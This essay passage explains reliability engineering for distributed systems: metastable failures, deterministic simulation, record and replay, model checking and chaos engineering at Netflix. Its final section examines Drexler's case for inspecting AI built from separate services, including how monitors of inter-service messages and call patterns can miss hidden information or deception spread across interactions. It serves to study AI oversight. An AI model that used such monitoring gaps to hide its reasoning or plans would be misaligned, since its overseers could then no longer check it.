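Caches can cause the same trouble in a system with very few boundaries. Suppose a monolith looks for data in a cache, queries a database if the data isn't there, and adds the result to the cache. If the cache loses its contents, every request goes to the database, which slows down. The monolith stops waiting before the slow results arrive, so it never adds them to the cache, and the database stays overloaded. Huang and colleagues reproduced this with one web application, one cache and one database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest choosing a few requests at random and waiting for their results however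 long they take, so that the cache gradually refills.

Metastable failures therefore have causes other than splitting a system into services, though splitting probably creates more opportunities for them. A function call inside one process can't get lost on a network, so programmers rarely need to retry it. If the gateway, checkout and payment code from the earlier example were in one program, only the customer's app and that program's database calls would need retries. One press of "buy" could then cause at most 9 database requests instead of 81. One team would also be more likely to own the whole loop.

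We can't tell from the incident data how large this effect is, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare services with monoliths. University slides titled *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability* attribute about 20% of cloud incidents to interactions between systems but give no equivalent figure for interactions between modules.

Service boundaries can also make recovery easier, because engineers can limit the traffic that crosses them. In October 2025, AWS's engineers reduced the work going to the lease manager and restarted only some of its machines. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running the whole time. If a single program gets stuck in a loop like the one at Twitter, engineers may have to restart all of it.

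## Can a failure in a distributed system be reproduced?

In the AWS outage of October 2025, two copies of the Enactor interfered with each other only because one was unusually slow at the wrong moment. If an engineer gave the same software the same plans again, it would probably work. Engineers use the term nondeterminism when the same inputs can lead to different behaviour.

Nondeterminism makes failures hard to study and repairs hard to check. If a bug strikes one run in 1,000, and an engineer makes a change that does nothing and then tests the system 1,000 times, the chance of seeing no failure is

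0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of the time, the useless change would look like a repair.

### Why two runs differ

Some of the variation comes from clocks. If the checkout waits at most two seconds for the stock service, the order goes through when the reply takes 1.99 seconds but not when it takes 2.01. Some comes from threads, which are sequences of steps that a program can run at the same time. The operating system decides when each thread runs, so two threads may both read "one kettle left" before either records a sale, or one may finish before the other reads the stock count. Messages between services can also arrive in a different order each time. And when a machine crashes, the result depends on whether it had already charged the card.

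Clocks and threads also make runs vary in a monolith, while the other two sources of variation arise mostly when a system uses a network. Very small delays can change a run. Pshenichkin points out in *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* that even a simple processor operation takes a varying amount of time, which can change the order of two events.

Machines' clocks disagree slightly, so they can't always show which event came first. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier in the same process, or if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt. If A happened before B and B before C, then A happened before C. If neither of two events happened before the other by this definition, they are concurrent, and either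 could have come first.

For example, if the checkout asks the stock service for a kettle and then asks the payment service to charge the card, the first request happened before the charge, but the stock service's reservation and the charge are concurrent. This ordering helps an engineer look for a cause, because one event can influence another through messages only if it happened before it. Events can also affect each other without messages, such as by slowing down a shared machine.

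The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Two processes that take 10 steps each can interleave in

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

ways. With three such processes, the number is 30! / (10!)³, or about 5.5 trillion. At 1,000 runs a second, trying each order once would take about 176 years.

Messages rule out some orders. If the first process sends a message at its fifth step and the second receives it at its sixth, 60,626 of the 184,756 orders become impossible, about a third. Most of the remaining orders are usually harmless. Random testing still has a chance of finding a typical bug because the bug depends on the order of only a few steps.

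### Pausing or recording a run

Stopping a distributed system to look at it can change what it does. *DDB* (Yan, He and Park, 2026) reports timeouts of 100 to 500 milliseconds in three open-source systems. If an engineer pauses one process for a few seconds, those timeouts expire, and the other machines may start recovering from a crash that never happened. The engineer would then be studying the recovery instead of the original failure.

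Yan and colleagues' debugger, DDB, pauses every process at the same time and hides the pause from them, so no timeout expires. It also shows the chain of calls from one service back to the next. In a user study, participants located every fault with DDB but only 38.5% with ordinary debuggers and tracing. DDB makes test versions of service systems nearly as convenient to explore as a monolith. But the engineer still has to make the failure happen while DDB is attached, and Yan and colleagues exclude bugs that depend on the exact interleaving of threads.

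Record and replay makes failures reproducible for a program on one machine. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool from Mozilla that works this way. rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. If a program starts from the same state and receives the same data at the same moments, it does the same thing again.

So rr logs what reaches the program from outside, such as the contents of a file, a network message or the time. During replay, rr supplies the logged result instead of opening the file or contacting the network.

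It also has to log when the operating system interrupted the program, because an interruption one step later could change the outcome. Processors can count the instructions they execute, but the count is unreliable, partly because some restarted instructions are counted twice. O'Callahan and colleagues found one reliable counter on Intel processors, which counts conditional branches (the points where a program chooses between two paths). They combine this count with the values the processor is working on to identify the exact moment of the interruption.

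To avoid logging every conflict between threads, rr runs only one thread at a time and records each switch. Programs that use little parallelism, including Firefox running its own tests, take less than twice as long as usual, but programs that keep many cores busy slow down much more. The method also hides a few bugs that occur only when cores access memory simultaneously.

A monolith on one machine is therefore a good candidate for rr. The tool can record several processes together, so an engineer could also record a small copy of the online shop on a laptop. Recording a large service system takes much more storage, because every service has to log every message it receives in full. A service that receives 10,000 one-kilobyte messages a second would log about 864 gigabytes a day. The recording also has to be running before the failure occurs.

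Researchers have reduced some of this overhead for scientific computing. *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* (2026) reports that the main overhead comes from making threads wait for each other to write to the log. Its method lets each thread record separately, and it remained efficient with 4,800 threads. But such programs are easier to record than a shop that depends on other companies' services.

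The shop can log the bank's replies, for instance, and replay its own side of a failed payment exactly. That may be enough to find a bug in the shop's code, but the replay won't show why the bank refused the card. The log is also less useful for testing a repair, because the repaired code may send the bank a different request, for which the log has no reply.

### Putting a whole cluster in one process

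With deterministic simulation testing, engineers don't need to log everything, because they control all the sources of variation from the start. FoundationDB, a database that runs across many machines, is the best-known example. According to *Correct and robust, choose both*, FoundationDB's developers built it entirely in simulation for the first 18 months, before it sent a real network packet.

The method works like this:

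1. The engineer starts one process with a single thread, which contains every simulated machine. Only one machine acts at a time, so the operating system has no influence on the order.
2. The simulator replaces the network, disks and clock. When a machine sends a message, the simulator adds its arrival to a list of future events.
3. A random number generator chooses how long each message takes and which faults occur. It starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices.
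4. The simulator takes the earliest event on the list, moves the clock to that time and runs the code that handles the event. This may add more events.
5. The simulator checks whether the system has broken a rule. If so, it reports the seed, and anyone can use that seed to repeat the run.

The online shop could have the fault described earlier, in which a cancellation overtakes a reservation. One seed might produce this run:

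| Simulated time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The checkout asks for a kettle. The generator chooses a delay of 2,600 ms. |
| 2,000 ms | The checkout stops waiting and sends a cancellation. The generator chooses a delay of 5 ms. |
| 2,005 ms | The cancellation arrives. The stock service finds nothing to cancel. |
| 2,600 ms | The reservation arrives. The stock service holds a kettle that nobody is buying. |

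The simulator skips the two-second wait and jumps straight to the timeout. After the failure, the engineer can add logging to the stock service and run the same seed again. The seed reproduces the run only with matching code, though. If a repair changes how many random numbers the system uses, the rest of the run may be completely different, so the engineer should also test the repair with many new seeds.

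FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes simulated faults, including broken connections, slow machines, full disks and failed data centres, that happen much more often than in real life. FoundationDB's engineers once competed to design the fault that was best at exposing bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", cuts off the network connections of randomly chosen machines one by one over a few seconds, then restores them one by one in a different random order.

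The database runs real work during these faults. In one test, the stored items form a ring, and each transaction rearranges the ring without breaking it. If two transactions interfere with each other, they may break the ring, which is easy to detect.

FoundationDB's engineers run tens of thousands of simulations a night and estimate that these add up to roughly a trillion CPU-hours. The estimate gives extra credit for the intensity of the faults, so it isn't a measurement of processor time. Even at 50,000 simulations a night for ten years, each simulation would have to count for more than 5,000 hours to reach that total. The engineers also think they probably couldn't have built the database without simulation. They are in a good position to judge, but they don't say how many bugs simulation found or missed.

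A simulator can itself have hidden nondeterminism. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a simple check for this. At the end of each run, the simulator draws one more random number and records it as a fingerprint. If two runs with the same seed made different numbers of random choices, their fingerprints will almost certainly differ. Such checks revealed nondeterminism in December 2023, and the developers treated it as a high priority.

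### What a simulator can miss

TigerBeetle, a company that makes a database for financial transfers, designed the database to run in a simulator. In production, it runs on several machines, called replicas, that each hold a copy of the data. The simulator runs the real code of all the replicas in one process. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) claims that the simulator can explore in minutes situations that would take months to occur in production.

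The simulator can also inspect the internal state of every replica. With three replicas, two are enough to answer customers, so the third can be stuck while the database looks healthy. In simulation, TigerBeetle checks each replica separately and confirms that all of them have carried out the same operations in the same order.

An outside test showed how well this works and where it falls short. Jepsen, a consultancy, tests databases by running the real programs on real machines, injecting faults and comparing the results with a model. Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, reports a Jepsen test that TigerBeetle paid for. It found seven types of crash and two errors in results, one of them only in a feature added for the test. Three of the findings show what the simulator's tests lacked:

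| What Jepsen found | Why the simulator missed it |
|---|---|
| Some searches with two conditions left out results | The test data never made the search skip ahead in an index |
| A server could crash at startup if one bit changed in unused disk space | The simulator damaged whole disk sectors, never single bits |
| Servers could crash during upgrades | TigerBeetle had no random tests of upgrades between versions |

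The search error is the most surprising, because the simulator and three other random testing programs all ran searches but missed it. To find transfers that meet two conditions, TigerBeetle reads two sorted lists and looks for entries that appear in both. The bug was in the code that skips ahead in one list when it is behind the other.

TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that the engineers had simplified the test data to make the right answers easy to predict. Matching transfers therefore always sat next to each other in both lists, so the search never needed to skip, and more runs wouldn't have helped. When the engineers switched to less orderly data and a detailed model of the correct answers, the tests found the bug easily.

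Jepsen also found that stopping one of five machines could raise the fastest response time from under a millisecond to ten seconds. TigerBeetle later added speed tests to its simulator and made the database much less sensitive to such failures.

Even so, Kingsbury found that the database met its main guarantee about the order of transactions despite crashes, network failures, clock errors and disk damage. He gives much of the credit to TigerBeetle's simulation and other tests. His assessment is stronger evidence than TigerBeetle's own claims, although Jepsen's tests can't prove that no errors remain. Those tests are also nondeterministic, so they and the simulation complement each other. Jepsen discovered the search error on real machines, and TigerBeetle then reproduced it exactly.

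Outside tests can also reveal that a system's own records are wrong. In late 2026, Jepsen reported that Orkes Conductor, a workflow engine that runs and records the steps of a process, could mark a workflow as completed without running it. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

### Making ordinary programs repeatable

FoundationDB and TigerBeetle wrote their databases with simulation in mind, but most companies already have software they can't easily rewrite. Antithesis sells a testing service that runs such software on a deterministic hypervisor. The hypervisor places the whole system in one virtual machine on a single processor core and controls everything that could vary.

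Pshenichkin, who helped build the hypervisor, says time was the hardest part. When a program requests the time, the hypervisor returns a simulated time based on how much work the processor has done. The counter that measures this work miscounted about once per trillion instructions, which the engineers also had to work around. Because a single core is slow, Antithesis runs many separate copies of the system, each exploring different events.

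Antithesis advertises that its simulator is "100% deterministic" and finds the cause of every bug automatically. The second claim is especially ambitious, because even with a perfect replay, an engineer must still decide what the system should have done. The simulator's usefulness has some outside support from Jepsen, which says that its own tests and Antithesis together helped find serious errors in Bufstream, a system for passing messages between programs. One error lost data that Bufstream had confirmed as saved, even when every machine was healthy.

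An independent project also suggests that the basic method works. Brink (2026), an organization that supports Bitcoin software development, describes how one of its developers spent more than eight months building a deterministic hypervisor with the AI model Claude. A major difficulty was stopping a program at an exact instruction. The processor's alert arrived up to 301 instructions late, so the hypervisor had to stop the program early and step through the remaining instructions one at a time. A feature of newer Intel processors removed most of the delay.

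Brink's hypervisor also gives each virtual machine only one processor core and treats all instructions as taking the same time. Runs can still be repeated, but the simulated clock is a poor guide to real speed. A test might reproduce the logic of a retry storm without showing how much traffic would start one in production.

### Checking the design instead

Simulation tries some of the possible orders, but model checking can try all of them, at least for a simplified description of the system. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that Amazon's engineers had used the specification language TLA+ this way since 2011. According to the TLA+ Conference's *TLA+ at AWS*, Amazon's engineers have made more than 100 TLA+ models.

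An engineer describes the system's possible states, the steps between them, and a rule that must always hold. A program then explores every state the system can reach. For the kettle, it would try both orders in which the reservation and cancellation can arrive, and the cases where either gets lost. It would quickly find the order that breaks the rule.

Model checkers can often examine each state of a system once instead of following every order of steps separately. Two processes with 10 steps each have 184,756 possible orders, but if the system's state depends only on how many steps each process has completed, from 0 to 10, there are only 11 × 11 = 121 states. Real designs also have messages in transit and stored data, which can multiply the states until the checker runs out of time or memory, so engineers leave as much detail as they can out of the models they check.

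Whether a model can reproduce a failure depends on what the model leaves out. A model of AWS's Enactor would have to treat checking a plan and applying it as separate steps to show the October 2025 failure, because the plan became out of date between the two. The checker could then find the failure and list the events that led to it.

Engineers can also use a model to make a design faster. Brooker and Desai report that AWS modelled how one of its databases commits transactions and found that it could safely commit them in 1.5 network round trips instead of two.

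But a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. TigerBeetle's search error was a wrong condition in a component that a model of how the replicas agree would normally omit. Engineers can narrow the gap between design and code by combining formal models with deterministic simulation. *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) uses a deterministic simulator to test whether real blockchain code conforms to a formal model.

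### What has to fit inside the simulator

An engineer can usually repeat a distributed failure exactly only if someone designed the system for it or can bring every part into the simulator. Pshenichkin explains that a single real connection to the outside makes the whole run nondeterministic. The shop could put its own services on Antithesis's hypervisor if they run on suitable processors and in containers, a standard way to package programs. It would have to replace the bank with a mock, a program that imitates the bank's replies.

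A deterministic simulator also reproduces the errors in its mocks, so Dubray's payment software would have passed against its faulty emulator every time.

Developers of AI agents face a similar limit when they rely on a model run by another company. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. A script replaces the model and supplies chosen replies, and a fake clock lets minutes of retries finish in milliseconds. The method requires three runs to match byte for byte before anyone changes the code. These tests can show how the software handles a given reply, but not which replies the real model will give, so the method also includes runs with real models.

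Size is another limit. Meta's 12 million running copies of services could never share one processor core, so its engineers would have to simulate only a small group of services at a time, with stand-ins for the rest. The failure they want to reproduce might depend on a service outside the group.

Brooker and Desai say that teams at AWS use the method widely, but that many experienced engineers who join the company have never encountered it.

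Simulation temporarily removes the boundaries between processes. FoundationDB's machines run separately in production, but in simulation they share one process, one thread and one clock, so an engineer can examine them all at once. Google's Service Weaver already lets components share a process, which would remove network calls from a test, but engineers would still have to control the threads and the clock.

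## What does breaking a system on purpose teach?

In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as a crashed machine or a slow service, in a real system while customers are using it, and measure what happens. They can do this even with a system the size of Meta's, which is too large to simulate.

Much of the practice comes from Netflix. For years the company ran Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all Netflix engineers came to design services that could survive the loss of a machine. Netflix then added monthly "Chaos Kong" exercises, in which engineers redirect customers as if an entire Amazon region had failed.

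### From random shutdowns to controlled experiments

Basiri and colleagues turned these exercises into a method:

1. Choose a measurable output that shows whether the system is working normally.
2. Predict that a particular fault won't change it.
3. Cause the fault for one group of users and leave a similar group alone.
4. Look for a difference between the two groups.

Netflix's main measure is the number of videos that customers start each second. An online shop might count completed purchases. Both reflect what customers experience, whereas an internal measure such as processor load can look alarming even when no customer has noticed a problem. The method also assumes that complex systems behave regularly enough to predict. Video starts rise and fall in much the same way every day, so engineers can recognize an unusual change.

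Netflix experimented on its real system because it couldn't build a full copy for testing. Even if it had built one, the copy would differ, since simulated customers don't behave quite like real ones.

### Slowing down the email service

Suppose the online shop gets 1,000 orders a minute, and its engineers believe that a slow email service wouldn't stop anyone from buying. They randomly put 1% of customers in a test group and another 1% in a control group. For 30 minutes, they delay the checkout's calls to the email service by 5 seconds for the test group, and each group places about 300 orders. The engineers measure the share of orders that end with the customer seeing a confirmation page. This is normally 95%, and the experiment stops automatically if the test group's share falls below 80%.

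If the checkout waits for the email call, as in Google's sample shop, and the customer's app times out after 3 seconds, nobody in the test group sees a confirmation. The experiment stops after perhaps ten or twenty orders, and the engineers have learned that their belief was wrong. They can change the checkout to queue the email and return immediately, then repeat the experiment.

They could easily have missed this if they had counted completed orders in the checkout's own records. The checkout did charge the cards and ship the goods, so the count would be the same in both groups. If customers saw an error and pressed "buy" again, the test group would even seem to be buying more.

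Smaller effects are harder to detect. With 300 orders in each group, chance alone often makes the groups differ by up to

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. If the slow email service spoiled one order in 100, the engineers probably wouldn't notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 8,000 orders in each group, which would take more than 13 hours.

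### What Netflix's experiments found

Netflix automated this kind of experiment with a system called ChAP. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version. To test what happens when service A can't reach service B, ChAP sets up two small copies of A, one for a control group of users and one for a test group whose calls to B fail or slow down. If A normally has 180 servers and each group contains 1% of users, each copy has two servers.

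The separate copies make the experiment more realistic. If the shop spread its slowed orders across all its checkout machines, each machine would handle only an occasional slow one. On a small copy, the slow orders pile up as they would if the fault affected everyone.

ChAP runs experiments only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and never while Netflix is moving customers between regions. Together, the experiments can affect at most 5% of a region's traffic. ChAP receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second and ends an experiment early if too many customers have trouble.

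Few teams chose to run experiments themselves, so Netflix built another program, Monocle, to generate them automatically. These experiments revealed several timeouts that engineers had set wrongly and some services that were more essential than their owners intended.

In one experiment, ChAP delayed one type of call by about 0.9 seconds. Netflix's software gives each type of call a limited number of threads, ten by default. If every call takes 0.9 seconds, ten threads can handle only about 11 calls a second. The threads filled up, and the software rejected further calls. It then stopped making the calls for a while and gave every caller a default answer. The timeout was too long for that number of threads and much longer than almost any normal call needed, so the remedy was to shorten it. Someone checking either setting alone might not have seen a problem.

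The experiments also missed some problems. One showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors. But Netflix had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, and ChAP couldn't simulate that fault. A fault that stops all video on one unusual brand of television would also be easy to miss, because it would barely change the total number of video starts. Basiri and colleagues don't report whether outages became rarer, so their account shows that experiments find real weaknesses but not how much they improve reliability.

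### Working backward from success

Testing one fault at a time isn't enough, because a well-designed system can often survive any single fault. But if 100 services can each fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. Netflix used to rely on people to choose which ones to test. According to InfoQ (2016), an engineer, Kolton Andrus, met each team, discussed what could go wrong and set up the tests by hand. He then came across a talk by Peter Alvaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, about a method called lineage-driven fault injection.

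Alvaro's method starts with something that went right and asks why. A system that tolerates faults has more than one way to produce the right result, so a set of faults can do harm only if it blocks every way. In the online shop, a search for the ways to look up a price might go like this:

| What the engineers break | Does the customer see a price? | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | The price came from a cache |
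| The cache | Yes | The price service got it from a database instead |
| The cache and the price service | No | This pair of faults causes a failure |
| The cache and the database | No | So does this pair |

After the second row, the engineers know two ways to get a price. To block both, the faults must satisfy

cache fails AND (price service fails OR database fails).

A program called a solver finds the smallest sets of faults that make this true, which are the pairs in the last two rows. Engineers then inject only those sets, as *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) explains. They don't need to break the price service or the database alone, because the cache would still supply the price. If the customer had seen a price in the third row, the system must have had another way to get it, which the engineers would add to the formula.

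Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues tried this in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016) on the request that loads Netflix's app and its first list of videos. That request involves about 100 services, according to Alvaro and Andrus in *Monkeys in Lab Coats*. After just under 200 experiments, the method had no combinations left to test. It had found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching videos, several of which required a combination of faults.

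The comparison with 2¹⁰⁰ exaggerates the reduction, because in nearly all of those combinations dozens of services fail at once, and nobody would test them. Testing every service alone and every pair would take 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 experiments. Needing only 200 is still a large reduction, especially as the method can also identify sets of three or more services to test.

Netflix also learned more about its own system from the experiments. When one cache failed, the request still succeeded, but its trace included several services that had not appeared before. A map based on ordinary traces would have omitted those calls until a real cache failure.

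Alvaro and colleagues call their results preliminary. They couldn't replay a customer's request, so they treated all requests that used the same services as repeats of the same request. They counted a failure only if more than 75% of the affected requests went wrong, so a combination of faults that hurt half of them wouldn't count. Their formula also ignores timing. Zhang and Ferydouni (2021) inject faults only after particular messages have passed between services, and report that this can expose a new class of bugs.

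### Could ordinary tests find the same bugs?

Most accounts of chaos engineering come from people with a stake in it. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of which were on the websites of companies that sell tools. The review deliberately excluded academic papers, but it gives an idea of where engineers get their advice.

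Meiklejohn (2022), in *Understanding why Resilience Faults in Microservice Applications Occur*, studied 50 talks from 32 companies and concluded that developers could have found many of the bugs before release. Expedia, for example, ran an experiment to check that when one service failed, its caller would call another. A developer could check that on a laptop, with a mock that returns an error.

Meiklejohn calls his analysis "extremely ad-hoc", but other evidence supports it. Netflix's engineers cite research by Yuan and colleagues, which found that 92% of catastrophic failures happened because programs mishandled errors that need not have been fatal. Meiklejohn later built a tool that injects faults during development, and reports in *Resilient Microservice Applications, by Design, and without the Chaos* (2024) that the tool found previously unknown bugs at one of the largest food delivery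 services in the United States.

Ordinary tests are much less useful when a failure depends on load. At Audible, a service returned an error when it couldn't find the chapter descriptions it expected for an audiobook. The app retried several times, then showed customers a vague error message. They pressed the retry button, and the extra requests brought down all of Audible. A test with a mock could have caught the mishandled error, but engineers would have needed a test with realistic traffic to learn that the retries could overload everything.

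### Experiments designed by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of designing experiments. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. ChaosEater reads a system's configuration files, writes tests that define normal behaviour, and generates a scenario such as a Black Friday sale. It then injects matching faults and changes the configuration until the tests pass.

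The researchers planted one weakness in each of two systems. A small web server would never restart after a crash, and a demonstration shop had only one copy of the service that customers connect to. ChaosEater fixed the web server in all five attempts and the shop in four of five. Each attempt cost less than a dollar and took 11 minutes for the server and 25 for the shop.

An engineer could have found both weaknesses by reading the configuration files, which ChaosEater also reads before it starts. The study therefore shows that a model can carry out the whole process cheaply, but it doesn't show that the experiments reveal anything an engineer couldn't learn from those files. ChaosEater also works only in test environments and can't change the services' code.

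Other researchers use models to invent the faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by two models with faults from a rule-based tool in OpenStack, software that companies use to run clouds. The models' faults had catastrophic effects in 28.6% and 22.7% of runs, compared with 4.3% for the tool's. This may be partly because the models and the tool put their faults in different functions. More damaging faults also aren't necessarily ones that would happen in practice. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), where models wrote tests for services, the variety of the results depended more on the instructions than on the model's size.

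### Why overloads can escape

An experiment shows how the system responds to one fault at one level of load. The result may not apply to a slightly larger fault, especially near the threshold for a metastable failure. In Huang and colleagues' test, one extra second of slowdown was enough to stop the database from recovering.

Limiting an experiment to a small share of orders protects customers, but it can also hide an overload. Suppose the checkout makes up to three attempts to reach a shared database, and an experiment causes every attempt to fail for 1% of orders. If the attempts still reach the database, its load rises by only 2%. If the same fault affected every order, the load would triple. A database that can handle one and a half times its normal load would therefore pass the experiment but fail in a real outage that affected every order.

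Netflix's engineers hoped that ChAP would catch a similar problem, in which service C becomes overloaded and the fallback in service A sends it even more requests. In their example experiment, only 0.15% of requests have faults, which would hardly affect C's load. The experiment could still show that A sends requests to C when something goes wrong, and an engineer who saw that might recognize the danger.

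Some overloads also happen only under a rare combination of conditions. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025) describes an AWS outage on 30 July 2024. A program that manages a group of servers moved too many small pieces of data onto a few of them. Those servers then sent status reports so large that they arrived late. The program therefore marked the servers as unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to others, which soon had the same problem. Crashing one server in a test would have exposed this, but only if the test had included enough pieces of data with little traffic.

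CSnake looks for such loops without needing all the conditions at once. It injects a fault into one of a system's existing tests and compares the run with a normal run of the same test. CSnake reports a possible loop if fault A leads to fault B in one test, B leads to A in another, and the conditions in the two tests seem compatible. It reported 15 new self-sustaining failures in five widely used systems. Developers had confirmed five of them and fixed two. The compatibility check is approximate, so some of the others may be false alarms.

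Even when an experiment does cause an overload, somebody still has to explain it. *SREGym* (2026) tests AI agents on failures that researchers inject into running services. In one metastable failure, the agents reliably found the trigger but almost never found the hidden configuration limit that made the system vulnerable. None worked out how the two interacted.

### Understanding or a substitute for it?

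Netflix's engineers began experimenting because they thought "a chief architect cannot hold all of the system's moving parts in their head." They also thought it impractical to predict the system's behaviour by combining specifications of its services. One could take this as a concession that nobody can understand a large service system by reading it. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon similarly describe companies moving from formal methods to large-scale testing.

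A more favourable reading is that experiments are a normal way to understand something complicated. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug works without knowing every step of how it works. Netflix's engineers made specific predictions about their system, found that some were wrong, and corrected them.

The email experiment partly supports both readings. After running it, the engineers can predict what a 5-second delay will do on an ordinary day. To predict what a 2-second delay will do during a sale, they need to know that the checkout waits for the email and that the app gives up after 3 seconds. They could learn that the checkout waits by reading its code, but in a system with thousands of calls, they might not have thought to look there without the experiment.

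Netflix's experience also suggests that experiments work best alongside inspection. Monocle gathered the services' timeouts on one page, and engineers found some mismatches just by looking at it. Alvaro's method needed so few experiments because it first worked out how each request had succeeded.

Dividing a system into services makes it easier to experiment on. Netflix could make calls to one service fail for 1% of customers, using libraries that all its services shared, and a service mesh could do the same. In a monolith, sending an email might start with an ordinary function call, and an engineer would have to add code to delay that call. But a monolith needs fewer of these experiments because fewer of its calls cross a network.

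The results go out of date quickly in either case. Netflix's engineers released code and changed settings hundreds of times a day, and Basiri and colleagues acknowledge that each change reduces confidence in earlier experiments. An auditor relying on the email experiment would have to check that the shop repeats it whenever the checkout, the email service or the customer's app changes.

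## Why might AI built from services be easier to inspect?

In ordinary software, an engineer who can't explain a service's behaviour can read its code. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers using millions or billions of learned values, and nobody can read those values the way a programmer reads code. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts this, warning that it "would be unwise to assume pervasive transparency", but argues that people could still understand and control a large system of such networks if they built it from separate services.

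In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. Some services develop new services, so the collection could eventually do whatever a single general agent could. Drexler addresses inspection most directly in a footnote, where he writes that "component-level opacity is compatible with effective system-level transparency". The footnote concerns research and development, which he considers transparent because people can inspect its separate tasks. He makes a similar argument about finished AI systems in a later chapter.

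Drexler borrows the idea from software engineering. He lists modularity, encapsulation (roughly what Parnas called information hiding) and client/server designs among the practices that help people analyse programs. If the interface of one of Parnas's modules left a question unanswered, a reader could look at the code inside. Looking inside a neural network rarely helps, so Drexler's argument depends on what an inspector can learn at the boundaries between services.

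### What an inspector could learn from outside

In one of Drexler's examples, an AI system organizes food production. Suppose it has a planner that calls separate services for recipes, purchasing and delivery, and each is a neural network.

Developers can control what information each service receives. If the purchasing service never gets customers' names, in training or in use, it can't pass them to suppliers. This holds however the services encode their messages, so an inspector doesn't need to read the messages. A service may infer things it wasn't told, but only within limits. As Drexler puts it, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contained no language. The card-number audit in the online shop was easy for the same reason.

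Developers can also monitor what passes between services. For example, developers could check whether the planner's messages reveal where customers live by training another network to predict addresses from them. The messages contain that information if the network succeeds and probably don't if it fails, although Drexler excludes cases where the sender is deliberately hiding something.

An inspector can learn more by noting which services a system calls during a task. Drexler describes this as a kind of "mind reading". A food system that calls a cooking service is unremarkable, but one that calls a service for making neurotoxins should trigger a warning. The inspector doesn't have to know how either service works. To make these calls more informative, developers could give the planner a good route-finding service during training. If training also favors a small, fast planner, it should rely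 on that service instead of developing its own route finding, so any route planning would show up as a call. This is plausible, but Drexler's chapter reports no experiment that tests it.

An inspector who looks only at the pattern of calls can still miss a harmful plan. If the planner orders peanuts for a customer with a peanut allergy, it calls the same recipe, purchasing and delivery services as for any other meal. Drexler doesn't claim that any particular set of these measures would be enough, and leaves that question to future experience.

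Rohin Shah restated Drexler's argument more strongly in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah writes that services interact through clearly defined channels, which make the whole system "interpretable and transparent" even if nobody can see inside the individual services. Drexler wrote that people can monitor the flows between services "if we choose", and that this makes "substantial" understanding possible. Shah's version makes transparency sound like a result of the design, while Drexler's still requires someone to monitor the flows.

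### What the argument assumes

Shah's version needs four premises, and experience with ordinary software partly supports and partly weakens each of them:

| Premise | Support from software | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| People know every channel between the services | A network can block any call that isn't on an approved list | Maps drawn from code or traces miss real connections |
| People can read what passes through the channels | Schemas list the fields that a message may contain | Two services can interpret the same price differently, one with tax and one without |
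| Each service has a bounded scope | An auditor can show that an email service never receives card numbers | A service may affect distant services through a chain of permitted calls |
| Knowing the flows is enough to predict or explain behaviour | Traces helped students find faults between services | Retry storms can arise when sound services exchange valid messages |

Developers have the most control over the channels between services, because they can restrict services to a fixed list of them. They would also have to control less obvious routes, such as a file that two services can both edit.

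The last premise is the hardest to guarantee by design. Drexler concedes that some configurations of stable components "could exhibit problematic emergent behaviors of unexpected kinds". He expects developers to notice which architectures cause problems and avoid them, perhaps with help from AI. Engineers do learn this way, but the code behind AWS's 2021 outage had run for years before its flaw appeared.

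Drexler also argues that avoiding such behaviour is "inherently more tractable" than controlling a self-modifying agent that might act as a superintelligent adversary. That is probably true, but such an agent is an extreme alternative. A company could build one unified model, stop training it before release, and never let it modify itself. Drexler's comparison doesn't show that services would be easier to inspect than such a model.

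*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the AI alignment research group ARC, gives a related warning. It considers checking a model for deception one neuron at a time, on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptive. It calls this approach "extremely bad" because deception, like all cognition, "lives in how the components interact". This warning is about the parts of a single model, and a service can be far more capable than a neuron. Drexler also wants people to watch the interactions between services, so the warning mostly counts against approving services one by one. But it also suggests that every message between services could look harmless even if the whole exchange was not.

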